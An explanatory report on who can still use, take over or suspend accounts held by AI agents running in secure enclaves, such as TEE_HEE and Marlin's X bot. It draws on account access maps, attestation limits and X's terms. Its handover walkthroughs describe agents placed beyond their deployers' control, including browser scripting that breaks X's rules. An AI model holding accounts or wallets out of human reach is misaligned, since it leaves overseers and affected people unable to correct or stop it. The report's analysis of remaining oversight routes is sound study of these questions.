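# Who can still recover, freeze or ban the accounts of an AI agent that runs in a secure enclave

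## Background: agents in enclaves and the accounts they use

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as posting, answering messages, buying and selling, and then carries them out. It needs accounts to do this, and somebody has to hold the passwords and keys. Usually the deployer, the person or team that set up and launched the agent, holds them. Some builders instead run the agent in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. The program inside creates new passwords and keys and keeps them secret from everyone outside. TEE_HEE, an agent launched on 29 October 2024 according to Phala, a supplier of enclave software, did this with an account on the social network X for a week. Its builders programmed it to write the account's credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator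 could take the account back. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, the agents of Spore.fun, another 2024 project, hold their own wallets and social media accounts and launch tokens to pay their running costs.

A social media account is an entry in a company's records, stored on the company's servers and not in the agent's enclave. Sealing the password in the enclave does not affect that entry. The builders' claim that the agent owns its accounts and that no human controls them therefore needs checking.

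### What an enclave hides and what an outsider can check

An AI agent normally runs on an operating system. On a rented machine, the operating system in turn runs on a hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to divide one computer among many customers. Whoever controls either layer can copy a password out of the agent's memory or change what the agent does. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), prevents this for the program inside it. The processor isolates that program's memory so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can inspect it or tamper with it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, notes that most mobile phones already contain a TEE, which protects data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD also have TEEs, which makes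 it practical to run an agent inside one.

Sealing alone would convince nobody, since a deployer could falsely claim to be using an enclave. Enclaves therefore use remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that lets outsiders learn which code is running. Nous Research, an AI company whose staff built TEE_HEE with people from Teleport and Flashbots, lists the statement's main contents: a hash of the whole software image (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the image does), a field that the program fills in itself, a description of the hardware's configuration, and a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer, in this case Intel. A sceptic can download the published source code, build it, compute its hash and compare that with the hash in the statement. If the hashes match and the signatures are valid, that code was running in genuine Intel hardware at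 the moment of signing.

A sceptic still has to read the code, because a program that emails the password to its author after a week would get an attestation just as valid as a program that doesn't. The attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. Nous Research, for instance, trusted an outside service to run the language model.

How well an enclave protects its contents depends partly on where the machine is. Enclaves, as Allen and colleagues explain, protect against attackers who work through software. The server designs that now dominate gave up much of the older protection against physical tampering in return for speed and capacity. They encrypt memory so that the same data always produces the same encrypted output, and the TEE.Fail attack exploits this by tapping the connection between processor and memory. That would be difficult for a deployer who rents an enclave in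 a large cloud company's data centre and much easier for one who keeps the machine under a desk, and a plain attestation does not show which is the case. Enclaves can also fail against software attacks, as when the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in the processor's own low-level code, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations. Finally, everyone relies on the manufacturer, which could in principle sign a false attestation.

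So "cannot read" means roughly "cannot read without a serious attack on the hardware". This matters less than one might expect for accounts at companies, since even a perfect enclave would not change what the company can do with the account.

### Why anyone wants the proof

Nous Research describes the motive as the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X whose operators copied out the model's text and posted it by hand. Outsiders could not tell whether they copied it faithfully. A developer who has the password can also post or delete in the agent's name without leaving a trace that followers would recognise. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because nobody can verify that the developer has forgotten it.

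*VET Your Agent* (2025) similarly holds that an agent's autonomy is nominal if the operator of its host machine can override or impersonate it. The paper concludes that this is true of today's agents marketed as autonomous. Hu and Fangting observe that deployers launch such agents mostly to earn money by trading, selling analysis or issuing tokens. The proceeds go into a wallet that belongs to the agent, so anyone who pays into it has an interest in knowing whether the deployer can empty it.

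Other people want assurance that a human does stand behind the agent. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* covers AgentKit, a toolkit from World, a company that scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique person. A verified person can delegate that proof to an agent, so that a website can see that one real human is behind it without learning who. Attestation can serve oversight too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that TRACE, a specification for which the Linux Foundation announced neutral governance in August 2026, uses hardware-signed records of the software, policies and tools involved in an agent's work. These aims are compatible, since a person can be answerable for an agent she cannot steer, but proof that nobody can interfere with an agent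 doesn't tell a website who is answerable for it.

### Credentials, sessions and access tokens

A credential is anything that gives access to an account, such as an email password, a code sent by text message, or the recovery phrase of a cryptocurrency wallet. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which software can rebuild a lost key.

A session starts when a user logs in and lets the site keep recognising the browser, so the user doesn't have to retype the password for every click. If someone reads her mail on a library computer and leaves without logging out, the session stays open, and the next visitor can read and send her mail without knowing the password.

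An access token is a revocable permission that a platform issues to let a program act through an account without the password. "Platform" here means any company that keeps accounts on its own servers, such as a social network, an email provider or an exchange. When a shop owner connects a scheduling app to her shop's social media page, the platform gives the app a token. She can cancel the token later without changing her password.

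*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for safer agent logins, criticizes the current practice of giving agents "exportable" bearer secrets, which work for whoever has a copy. Shutting a deployer out therefore takes more than changing the password, because a deployer who kept an open session or a token may still have a way in.

### A private key and a company's record

Most questions about who controls an agent's accounts depend on the difference between a private key and a password, which people tend to treat alike.

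A blockchain is a public ledger that thousands of independent computers keep in step. An address on it is a bit like an account number, and each ordinary address has a private key, which is a long secret number. To move money, the holder's software signs a transfer with the key and sends it to the network. The computers record the transfer if the signature fits the address and the money is there, without involving any support staff. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that in this model "possession of the key equals unilateral control". If a program generates the key inside an enclave and never lets it out, nobody else can sign for it, including the deployer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) is a little more cautious, and says that the enclave "is intended to resist extraction" of the key even by an attacker who has taken over the operating system.

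Logging in to a social network works differently. The user types a password, the company's server checks it against its records, and if it matches, the company's software opens a session. When the user posts, the same software writes the post to the company's database. The company carries out every step, and the password is part of its evidence that the right person is asking. The company may decide to rely on other evidence instead, such as a passport, or to ban the user, and its database will reflect that decision whatever the password is.

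In 2018 X, then called Twitter, banned the broadcaster Alex Jones for abusive behaviour, and in December 2023 Elon Musk, who by then owned the company, restored the account after polling users (Fortune, 2024). Neither step required anything from Jones. When his media business came up for sale in bankruptcy, X argued in court that accounts are its "exclusive property" and that users have only a licence, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Claims ‘Superior Ownership’ Over Alex Jones, Infowars X Accounts*. The parties had not yet argued this claim before the judge when Bloomberg Government published *Musk Flexes Muscle to Stop Infowars’ X Account Sale to The Onion* (2024). Whoever legally owns an account, X can ban or restore it, even if its password exists only in an enclave.

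The issuers of some tokens can freeze them at any address, and many agent wallets are not controlled by a single key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that single-key wallets suit agents poorly, and recommends wallets with spending caps, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation. The claim that an agent has its own wallet therefore does not establish sole key control, which means being the only party that knows the private key that authorises transactions from an address.

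### Using, taking over, stopping

"Control" of an account covers at least three powers, and different parties can have them. Using an account means acting through it, for example by posting, sending a message or making a payment. Taking it over means changing who can get in, typically by setting a new password or contact address so that the previous holder's credentials no longer work. Stopping it means keeping everyone from using it, temporarily or permanently. A session or an access token often gives its holder only the power to use the account. Account recovery is a form of taking over. The *Glossary* of NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as the ability "to regain ownership of a subscriber account", but a thief can use the same process if he convinces the company that he is the owner and has forgotten his credentials.

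Suppose Lena writes an agent that posts a harbour town's tide times on a social network. She opens the account herself, then performs a handover, which replaces the account's credentials with ones that exist only inside the enclave. She does this properly and leaves no session or token behind.

| Party | Powers before the handover | Powers after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, the deployer | use, take over, stop (by deleting the account) | none |
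| The agent's program in the enclave | whatever Lena's credentials allow | use, take over, stop (by deleting the account) |
| The social network | take over, stop | take over, stop |

The company that hosts the account's email address would need its own row. The social network could also use the account by writing a post into its own database, though it has little reason to.

A month later the agent publishes a wrong tide table, and the harbour master wants it removed. Lena cannot delete the post, and she can show this with the attestation and the source code. The harbour master then writes to the social network, which can remove the post, lock the account until someone passes a check, or suspend it. The enclave doesn't prevent any of this, because the network is only changing its own records. The network could even set a new password and give it to Lena, if she persuaded its staff that the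 account was rightfully hers. The handover took away Lena's powers over the account but not the network's, which were greater.

If the agent had also collected donations at a blockchain address whose key it alone held, the harbour master would have had no company to write to about moving that money. Hu and Fangting call agents unstoppable with this sort of case in mind. The word is wrong for the social media accounts that Spore.fun's agents also hold, and the remedies Hu and Fangting list for ownerless agents depend on companies at the edge of the blockchain refusing service. Allen and colleagues are more cautious even about wallets. They note that a wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each payment, which they class as automation rather than independence. Whoever runs the agent's machine can also switch it off.

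### The order of the checks

This report first lists everyone who can get into the account, to test the builders' claim that the deployer is shut out. If the list includes a forgotten phone number or a connected app, the claim has already failed. Even if it doesn't, the platform can still act, so the report next covers the grounds for action in its terms and bot rules (its conditions for accounts run by software). It then covers the proof of identity the platform can demand, from a phone code to a live face in front of a camera, which an agent may have no way to supply. Recovery comes next, because whoever can supply that proof may be able to get the account. The last topic is suspension, for readers who need the account stopped, whoever holds it.

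Accounts at exchanges and payment firms come next. They are custodial, meaning the firm holds the money and owes it to the customer, so the same questions apply, but with the customer's funds at stake. Wallets controlled only by a key come last because they are the only accounts for which there may be no company that can step in.

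## Listing everyone who can get into an account

Most accounts have more ways in than the login page, and people who hand an account over to an agent may close only the ones they remember. *User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the rest. The method maps a person's accounts, devices, passwords and documents together, because someone who can't guess a password may still be able to read the mailbox that receives the reset link, or open the letterbox where a new code arrives by post. The map can also show where losing one item would lock the user out permanently.

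### Drawing the map

The list starts with the account and every set of credentials that is enough to get in. If the site asks for a password and a code from a phone, those two make one set, since neither works alone. If the site also emails a reset link on request, the mailbox is a second set by itself. The next step is to add whatever gets someone into each item on the list, and to repeat this until nothing new turns up. The mailbox has its own password and perhaps a recovery phone number. The phone number depends on a SIM card and on a phone company that can issue a new one. Cooper (2024), in *PyTac*, a student project at the University of Edinburgh, recalls that attackers got into the account of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's former chief executive, by having his number moved to a different SIM. The finished list also names the people and companies that hold each item.

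Suppose that, before Lena handed over the tide-table account, its reset links went to her mailbox, the mailbox accepted a code sent by text, and her phone displayed texts on its lock screen. Her flatmate, who knows none of her passwords, could pick up the phone, use a texted code to get into the mailbox, request a reset link and set a new password. *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) explains its account maps with a very similar example. It calls such a route a backdoor, because a recovery method lets in somebody whom the normal login would keep out. The study mapped the accounts of twenty people and found that they didn't know how their accounts were connected and underrated the critical ones. Deployers of agents are presumably more careful, but the accounts they hand over usually started out as ordinary accounts that a person opened.

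An open session usually lets someone use an account but not take it over because, according to the same study, a company may ask for the password again before it changes any security setting. An access map for an agent should therefore have separate entries for using the account and taking it over.

Making one way into an account more secure doesn't protect the others. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) bases its score on the hardest item to obtain when a user needs several together, and on the easiest when any one of them is enough. The researchers couldn't examine every recovery mailbox behind the accounts they scored, so they gave those mailboxes the lowest score. An assessor should also give the lowest score to any mailbox for which the deployer offers no evidence.

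If the deployer cooperates, much of the map of who can get into an account can come from records. Bartholomä (2021), in *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposed building it from the data exports that privacy law requires companies to provide and from the user's own email archive. The map should also be dated because, as Radomirović (2025) notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, companies keep introducing and withdrawing login and recovery options, so a new route into the account can appear without the user doing anything.

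### The rule for who can get in

Formally, the map is a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*, *C*), where *V* is the set of accounts, devices and credentials, *E* is the set of arrows between them, and *C* is the set of arrow colours. An arrow from one item to another means that the first helps to open the second. Each colour of arrow arriving at an account represents a different method of getting in, which requires every item that those arrows come from.

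Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, in *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, extended this to situations that change as people gain access or add and remove credentials. Cooper, who turned their system into software, sets out their test for whether someone could get into an account. In slightly simplified notation, let *H* be the set of items a party holds, and let *N*(*m*, *v*) be the set of items that method *m* requires for account *v*. The party can get into *v* if, for some method *m*,

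*N*(*m*, *v*) is not empty, and *N*(*m*, *v*) ⊆ *H*.

When the test succeeds, the procedure adds *v* to *H* and tests everything else again. *H* can only grow and the map is finite, so the process ends, and the final *H* contains everything that party can reach. The flatmate starts with *H* = {locked phone}. The first round adds the text messages, the second adds the mailbox, and the third adds Lena's account. We can test the claim that no human controls an agent's account by running the procedure for each person involved and checking whether the account ends up in *H*.

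People can also get into an account together by combining what they hold. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) looks for the groups that can bring about a given action but couldn't if any member dropped out. It counts independent parties, however many devices each has, so Lena's phone, laptop and mailbox password would all belong to one party. It also counts powers to recover, update or replace something the same way as everyday powers. In its main example, a security protocol from the company Wu, Wang and Zhang work for, the normal procedure needs five independent parties, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three. The paper is a preprint without peer review and leaves open whether the real system has further routes, but the example shows why an assessor can't stop at the normal procedure.

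### TEE_HEE before and after the handover

TEE_HEE's builders began with a mailbox and an X account whose passwords they knew. Nous Research lists what had to change before the agent could have sole access, which amounts to five ways the deployer could get in. Three allow a takeover: the X password, the mailbox that receives reset links, and any phone number linked to the account. The other two, connected apps and open sessions, mainly let someone use the account. The builders don't say how many of these the account had at the time, but they wrote the program to remove whatever it found.

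The program ran a browser inside the enclave to script X's website, which X's rules forbid. It asked the builders for the mailbox's address and password, checked that the mailbox had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it generated itself. It then logged in to X, set a new password, and changed the linked email address to that mailbox's. It deleted any phone number, connected apps and sessions. Finally, it obtained an access token with permission to read, post and handle direct messages, which the agent used to post every thirty minutes.

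An auditor reading the source code should check the order of these steps. The mailbox has to come first, because a builder who still knew its password could request a reset link and undo the new X password. The program should also check the apps and the phone number again after it has ended every session, because someone with an open session might connect another app just after the program has cleared the list. Nous Research doesn't mention a second check, so an auditor would have to look in the code to find out whether there was one.

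Changing a password doesn't reliably end sessions either. Cooper logged in to a new Google account on two devices and changed the password on one, which stayed logged in. Google immediately logged the other device out of Google's own services, but it stayed logged in to an outside service that it had recently entered through the Google account. X and Cock.li, which hosted TEE_HEE's mailbox, may behave differently. But the step-by-step description covers ending sessions only on X, so an auditor should check whether a mail program already logged in to Cock.li would have kept working.

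The agent's token adds another party, because it works through an app that somebody has registered with X, and that person can withdraw the app's keys. *TEE-enabled Social Games* (Sun, MacArthur and colleagues) identifies this weakness in a magic show in which volunteers let an enclave post one message each from their X accounts. The enclave held only the tokens. The volunteers kept their passwords and could delete the posts or cancel the permission in X's settings, and the owner of the developer account could have stopped the whole show. An agent whose enclave holds only a token is in the same position. TEE_HEE's enclave also held the password, so the owner of the developer account could at most have interrupted the agent's posting. Nous Research doesn't identify that owner.

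If the program did everything its builders describe, the deployer's routes look like this:

| Route into the X account | Before the handover | After the handover | After seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| X password | open | closed | open |
| Mailbox that receives reset links | open | closed | open if the log includes its password |
| Linked phone number | open if there was one | closed | closed |
| Connected apps | open if there were any | closed | closed |
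| Open sessions | open if there were any | closed | closed |
| Number of routes | two to five | none | at least one |

The last column follows from the planned release of the credentials. The release adds a new way to get the X password, which requires both access to the log where the program prints it and a date at least seven days after launch. One route is enough for a takeover, so the builders' claim to have no access would hold only until the release date, which they published. The auditor should check who else could read the log, since they could get in too, and where the program gets the date, since a deployer who could set the clock forward could trigger the release early.

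The release would also never have happened if the deployer had switched off the machine on the third day and the program had kept no protected copy of its passwords. The account would have stayed on X's servers with nobody able to log in, and only X could have restored access.

### Marlin's account

*X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a similar handover made in 2025 by Marlin, a supplier of enclaves. Builders use "encumbrance" to mean putting an account beyond the reach of its original user. Marlin's staff opened a mailbox at Tuta, an email provider that requires no backup address and allows recovery only by a recovery phrase. They used the mailbox to open an X account and registered an app on X's developer site. A program in the enclave then replaced the mailbox's recovery phrase and password, changed the X password, revoked the app's old keys and created new ones.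 Because the program also controlled the app, Marlin's staff seem to have had no way back in through the developer account, which TEE_HEE's description does not rule out.

Marlin also deals with the lockout problem. The program doesn't store its passwords. It requests a string of data from Marlin's key service and uses a hash of that data as the password. The service returns the same data as long as the program's settings stay the same, so a restarted program can log in again. This adds the key service to the map as something that opens both the mailbox and the X account, because anyone who could get it to release the same data to a different program would have the password. Marlin says that no outside party can do this, but an assessor needs evidence about the key service as well as the enclave.

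An auditor should also look at the software that clicks through the web pages. Marlin used browser-use, in which a language model reads each page and decides what to do next. The program's settings include an OpenAI key, so the model probably ran on OpenAI's machines, outside the enclave. If the program sent it the page on which Tuta displayed the new recovery phrase, a copy of the phrase left the enclave during the handover. Marlin's post doesn't cover this, so the auditor would have to check the code to see what the program sends.

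Anyone can query the running program at an address named "verify_encumbrance", and Marlin lists what the answer guarantees:

- only the enclave knows the X password;
- only the enclave knows the mailbox password;
- the account has no backup email address, and its email address is the expected one;
- the developer site lists a single app, with the expected name;
- the program has regenerated the access tokens and keys.

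This list omits linked phone numbers and open sessions, although TEE_HEE's builders thought they had to close both routes. The point about the single app covers only apps registered on the developer site, and a connected app may belong to somebody else. Marlin's staff opened the account for the purpose, so it may never have had a phone number or an outside app. A stranger can't tell, and should mark those routes as open until Marlin shows otherwise.

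The "use" entry on this map is unusually long because Marlin connected the account to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can call. The enclave posts whatever text a caller submits with a fee of 0.0001 ether. Anyone with a wallet can therefore post from the account, but they can't take it over.

### What the attestation proves about the account

According to Nous Research, TEE_HEE's program requested its attestation immediately after resetting the account password and wrote the X username into the field that the program fills in itself. The builders reason that their code writes the username only once the agent has sole access, so a genuine attestation containing it shows that the handover took place. This depends on when the program requests the attestation. The builders say the program deletes the phone number, apps and sessions after it changes the password. If it requested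 the attestation between the password change and the deletions, the attestation would be valid even if a deletion later failed.

The check that the published code really ran also had gaps. Phala admitted that outsiders couldn't yet rebuild the system underneath the agent and get an identical copy, so they had to download the finished version and inspect it. Because the settings file contained secret keys, the builders published only a cryptographic proof that it named the right program. Outsiders can't read the other settings and have to work out from the source code whether any of them could alter the handover. Phala also published the attestation's measurements of how the system started. Two of the three registers that it assigns to the operating system's core and starting files contain only zeros, which means nothing was recorded in them. There may be a harmless explanation, but Phala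 doesn't give one.

If all of this checks out, the attestation covers the program and the pages it received from X's website at one moment, which showed that the new password worked and the phone number was gone. Intel's hardware signed for the program, but X signed nothing, so the assessor infers that X's records changed from the fact that code she has read, running where it should, received those pages from X.

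X can change its records the day after an attestation is made, and the attestation will stay valid. On 6 November 2024, eight days after TEE_HEE's launch, the deployer was supposed to have the password again, but anyone checking the signatures would have got the same result as on the first day. Wu and colleagues distinguish the power to make something happen from the power to produce the official account of it. TEE_HEE's enclave could produce strong evidence about a handover, but X could still reverse the handover.

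An outsider can query Marlin's program again at any time, which is better than relying on an old statement. But Marlin doesn't say whether the program logs in afresh for each query or repeats what it recorded during the handover. The published command is an ordinary web request to the machine's address, so the outsider also needs a way to confirm that the answer came from the attested enclave. Even a fresh login shows only what X's settings pages display. For example, it might not show an old email address that support staff would accept as evidence of ownership.

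### The companies that stay on the map

So far the map has covered the deployer. Two kinds of company belong on it as well, and no handover takes them off.

The platform comes first because it can act on its own records without any credential. The diagram needs an arrow from X's records to the account, in its own colour, with X written beside it as the holder. By the test above, X can always get in. Wu and colleagues would also count an outside service that can still accept or refuse a request as a party to the action rather than part of the background. The enclave needs X to publish a post, but X doesn't need the enclave, so the smallest group able to make a post appear is X alone.

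The mailbox host also belongs on the list. Cock.li and Tuta host the mailboxes to which X sends its reset links, and a host that can open a mailbox, or let someone else in, can request a link and use it. Hosts vary in how much they can do, but each stays on the list until there is evidence that it can't get in. Nous Research considered running a mail server inside the enclave instead. This would remove the mail company but add whoever controls the registration of the server's domain name, since they can redirect its mail. That registration is itself an account with a password and a recovery procedure, so the assessor has to list who can get into it too.

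The outside service that ran TEE_HEE's language model could not log in, but it supplied the text that the agent posted. It is worth noting under "use", because someone there could have made the account publish almost anything.

### If platforms ran their login in an enclave

TEE_HEE's builders saw that the platform was the weak point of their proof. Nous Research suggests that companies such as Twitter, TikTok or the payment firm Stripe could run part of their login and permission systems in an enclave that outsiders can verify. Autonomous agents could then "just run on them easily". It says many large technology companies already do this for privacy and compliance, but names none.

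The suggestion is only one sentence long, so this is one possible reading of how it could work. X would publish the code that decides who may log in and how a user may reset a password, and run that code in its own enclave. X's hardware could then sign a statement that an account has no phone number, or that the code gives staff no way to issue a new password. The assessor would no longer have to rely on web pages that the agent's program happened to load.

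This could change the power to take over an account more than any other. If the attested code handled every login and reset, and staff had no way to bypass it, X could no longer hand the account to Lena even if it wanted to. That is a lot to ask of a platform. The same code would prevent X from returning a stolen account to its owner unless it included an exception for theft, and that exception would give X a way to take over accounts again. X would also have to restrict its own ability to update the code. Wu and colleagues count the power to change a rule as a power over whatever the rule protects, and a company that can install new login code can use it to regain control of resets. Attestation would let outsiders notice the new code, provided that somebody kept checking.

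Who could use the account would change less, because X could still write a post into its own database without logging in. Readers could spot such a forgery if the agent signed each genuine post with its wallet key.

Putting login in an enclave would hardly change X's power to stop an account. The servers that store and display the posts would remain outside the enclave, so X could still hide the account, delete its contents or refuse its requests even while the enclave accepted the right password. To give up that power, a platform would also have to run its moderation and storage under attested code, which Nous Research doesn't propose.

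## Reading the platform's terms and bot rules

X can change its own records regardless of its contract. The contract is still worth reading to find out who can hold an account, what the holder has promised about software, who is responsible for what software does with the account, whether it can be transferred, and on what grounds X can close it. X is the example here because TEE_HEE and Marlin's agent both used it.

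### Collecting the right documents

X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), a filing with the state's attorney general, reproduces the full terms of November 2024. Under those terms, the user agreement consists of the terms themselves, the privacy policy and all of X's rules and policies. Anyone who connects a program through the API, X's official channel for software, also accepts X's *Developer Agreement*, last updated in October 2025. That agreement incorporates X's *Developer Policy* and, for automated actions, X's *Automation rules*.

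X's current terms took effect on 9 October 2026, and its automation rules date from April 2026. Its developer policy has no date, and X may change it without notice. Anyone who may later have to argue about an account should save dated copies of all three documents. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, keeps older versions of X's.

People who live in the EU, the EFTA states or the UK have a separate version of the terms, and their contract is with an Irish company instead of X Corp. An enclave has no country of residence, so the version that applies to an agent's account depends on where the account holder lives.

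### Who can hold the account

Terms of service usually state who may use the service near the top, under a heading such as "Who May Use the Services". Under its 2024 terms, X accepts only users who agree to form a binding contract and are at least thirteen years old. Someone with the authority to do so may also accept the terms for a child, a company, a government or another legal entity. The developer agreement has a similar clause, and neither document has a category for software.

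Lena therefore remains the holder of the tide-table account after the handover, even though she can't log in. If she had accepted the terms for a company, the company would be the holder, and people would still be running it. The claim that an agent owns its X account is wrong under X's contract, even if the enclave works perfectly. Lena can truthfully claim that she has shut herself out of an account that X still regards as hers.

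An agent that opened its own account would be a harder case, because no person clicked "accept". X could argue that whoever launched the program accepted through it, much as a shop is bound by the orders its stock software places. A court might instead find no contract. That wouldn't protect the agent, because nobody would have a contract to enforce if X closed the account.

The same difficulty arises whenever the terms change. According to X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who continues to use X on or after 9 October 2026 agrees to the new version. An agent that posts every thirty minutes, as TEE_HEE did, would have "agreed" within half an hour. X presumably treats this as the holder's agreement. X may show the notice in its app, where a deployer who has given up the password won't see it, so she has to check for new versions herself.

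### Who answers for what the software does

Searching for the word "responsible" usually finds the relevant clause. In its summary of the October terms, X says that users are responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". This looks like a rule written for agents, but "features" may mean only tools that X provides, and a builder could argue that an agent nobody can steer doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

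The automation rules leave less room for that argument. X holds users "ultimately responsible" for whatever is done with their accounts, including by linked outside applications, whether or not those applications were acting on the user's behalf. *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026), a ConductAtlas record, quotes the January 2026 terms, which also made users responsible for any content they post, including the output of AI tools they use through X.

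ConductAtlas counts clauses of this type on 298 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The count is rough, because one of its examples is a Snapchat clause about transferring rights, but a reader will probably find a similar clause on most other platforms.

Lena is therefore responsible for a wrong tide table that she can't delete. She has also made promises that only the program can keep. X's developer guidelines require an operator to stop contacting people who ask to be left alone, and to delete stored copies of X content within 24 hours of a request. An operator who loses access to the API must erase all X data within ten business days. X may also audit an operator once a year and expects reasonable access and records.

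Lena can't open the enclave for an auditor or delete anything inside it. She can meet these duties only if she built them into the program before the handover, for example by making it recognise the word "stop" and publish a log of what it does. An assessor can check the source code for these functions. If they are missing, Lena has accepted duties that she can no longer meet.

X's *Authenticity* (2025), a policy on fake accounts and manipulation, also lets the company suspend other accounts that it believes the same holder is using to get around a suspension. If X suspended the tide-table account and Lena started posting the tables from her own account, she could lose that one too.

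### Whether the account may change hands

X's software licence clause looks the most relevant, but it probably doesn't restrict the transfer of accounts. It gives each user a personal licence to use software such as X's app, which the user can't give, sell, share or transfer without X's written consent. It doesn't mention accounts. ConductAtlas' *Personal Non-Transferable License to Use Software* (2026) quotes the clause from a copy made on 1 October 2026, just before X's new terms took effect. ConductAtlas finds similar clauses on 249 of 343 platforms, so readers will often come across one and may mistake it for a ban on transferring accounts.

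X's actual ban is in its authenticity policy, which lists trading, buying or selling accounts and soliciting access to them as examples of "engagement spam", "including the temporary or permanent transfer or sales of accounts". Whether this covers a handover to an enclave is debatable. Afterwards only the program can use the account, and the builders themselves call the agent its owner, which sounds like a transfer. But the policy mentions transfers to illustrate a ban on trading, and Lena received nothing. X's terms also don't allow a program to hold an account, so there was nobody to transfer it to.

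The second reading fits the wording better, although X would decide first. Builders can rely on it only if they give up the claim that the agent owns the account. The handover is probably not a transfer if they say that the account is still the deployer's and that she runs it with unusual software, but X appears to forbid an arrangement in which the account belongs to the agent.

The developer agreement raises the same problem for access tokens and app keys. X forbids developers to give a third party any token, key or password for the API. A developer who puts keys into her own program isn't giving them to a third party. But Marlin's program revoked the keys that Marlin's staff knew and created new ones they never saw. This may breach the agreement if the program is an independent party rather than Marlin's tool.

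The holder still does not have to do the posting. X, for example, lets social media managers control accounts for other people as long as they follow the rest of its rules.

### On what grounds the account can end

Searching for "terminate" finds the clause that matters most to someone who wants an agent stopped. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination for Commercial Inviability or Legal Risk* quotes X's version as it stood in May 2026. X may suspend or terminate an account if it reasonably believes that:

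- the user has broken the terms or rules;
- the user creates a risk or possible legal exposure for X;
- X should remove the account because of unlawful conduct;
- X should remove the account because of prolonged inactivity;
- providing the service to the user no longer makes commercial sense.

Outside Europe, X may also end an account "for any other reason or no reason at our convenience", as far as the law permits. The EU and UK version of the terms omits this sentence.

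The October terms seem to keep most of this. ConductAtlas' summary, *X Terms of Service*, still lists inactivity, legal exposure and commercial viability as grounds. A language model wrote the summary and nobody checked it, so anyone who needs the "no reason" sentence should look for it in the current terms.

X can therefore close an agent's account without proving that the agent misbehaved. A letter to X from the harbour master's lawyer about the wrong tide table may be enough to create legal exposure. If Lena's enclave machine breaks down and the program loses its passwords, the account goes unused, and X may eventually remove it for inactivity.

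The warning may also go unread. According to ConductAtlas's record of the clause, X will make reasonable efforts to notify the user through the email address linked to the account or at the next login attempt. After a handover, only the program can open that mailbox. Unless its author programmed it to recognise and forward such messages, the deployer may first learn of the suspension when the profile disappears.

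Only a person or legal entity can challenge the decision in court. For users outside Europe, X sends disputes to the Texas courts, or to arbitration if those courts can't be used, and users give up jury trials and class actions where the law allows. According to ConductAtlas, users have one year to bring claims under federal law and two years and a day under state law. The 2024 terms also capped X's liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid it in the previous six months, whichever was greater. If X closed the tide-table account, Lena would have to come forward as its holder to sue, and she could hardly maintain in court that no human was involved.

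### What X's bot rules allow

X's automation rules allow accounts to automatically post weather data, news feeds and other information, and to post for entertainment. A bot that publishes tide times should be uncontroversial. The rules also let bots repost within limits but forbid automated likes.

X's rules are stricter for bots that contact people. A bot may reply only to users who have asked for a reply or clearly shown that they want one. It may send only one automated reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. It may not find strangers' posts by keyword and answer them. If AI writes the replies, the operator also needs X's explicit written approval in advance. Lena wouldn't need that approval while her bot only published tables, but she would if a language model answered sailors' questions about them.

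Developers must also give X a written description of how they plan to use the API. X treats the description as binding, and developers need approval before they change the use substantially. This works much better for software that does one job than for an agent that chooses its own projects, particularly if nobody can adjust the agent once it is running. If a deployer had registered one of Spore.fun's token-launching agents as a program that posts poems, its first token advertisement could count as a substantial change, and the deployer would have no way to make the agent wait for approval.

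Marlin's agent publishes callers' texts for a fee. In its developer policy, X forbids API users from selling actions on X, including posts, or receiving money or virtual compensation for them. The agent presumably posts through the API, since Marlin's program created its own API tokens. If so, charging for each post appears to break this rule, however small the fee.

X lets one person or organisation run up to ten accounts, and only for different purposes. A deployer who gives every agent in a large project its own account would soon reach that limit. If the deployer instead claims that each agent is a separate owner, X can ask who those owners are.

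An outsider can check some of these rules from the profile page, but others require the source code or the deployer's help:

| X's rule | Where to check | What X may do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The profile shows the "automated" label | Profile page | Limit the account's reach, lock it or suspend it |
| The bio names the operator | Profile page | Limit the account's reach, lock it or suspend it |
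| The bot has a link to a human-managed account | Profile page | Limit the account's reach, lock it or suspend it |
| X has approved AI-written replies in writing | The deployer's copy of the approval | Suspend the account or the app's API access |
| Software uses only the API | Source code, including the handover | Suspend the account permanently |
| The use matches the description given to X | The deployer's copy of the description | Suspend or end API access |

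The same columns work for other platforms, but the answers may differ. For example, a platform might allow automation only through special bot accounts, or might not require a label. Each platform needs its own table, filled in from that company's rules.

### The human whom X wants behind every bot

X's *About automated account labels* says that people create and manage automated accounts, and that these accounts must show a label and stay connected to a human-run account. When the person in charge turns the label on, X publicly displays who manages the bot. In its developer guidelines, X repeats the requirement, gives accountability and contact as the reasons, and also wants the bio to say that the account is a bot and who operates it.

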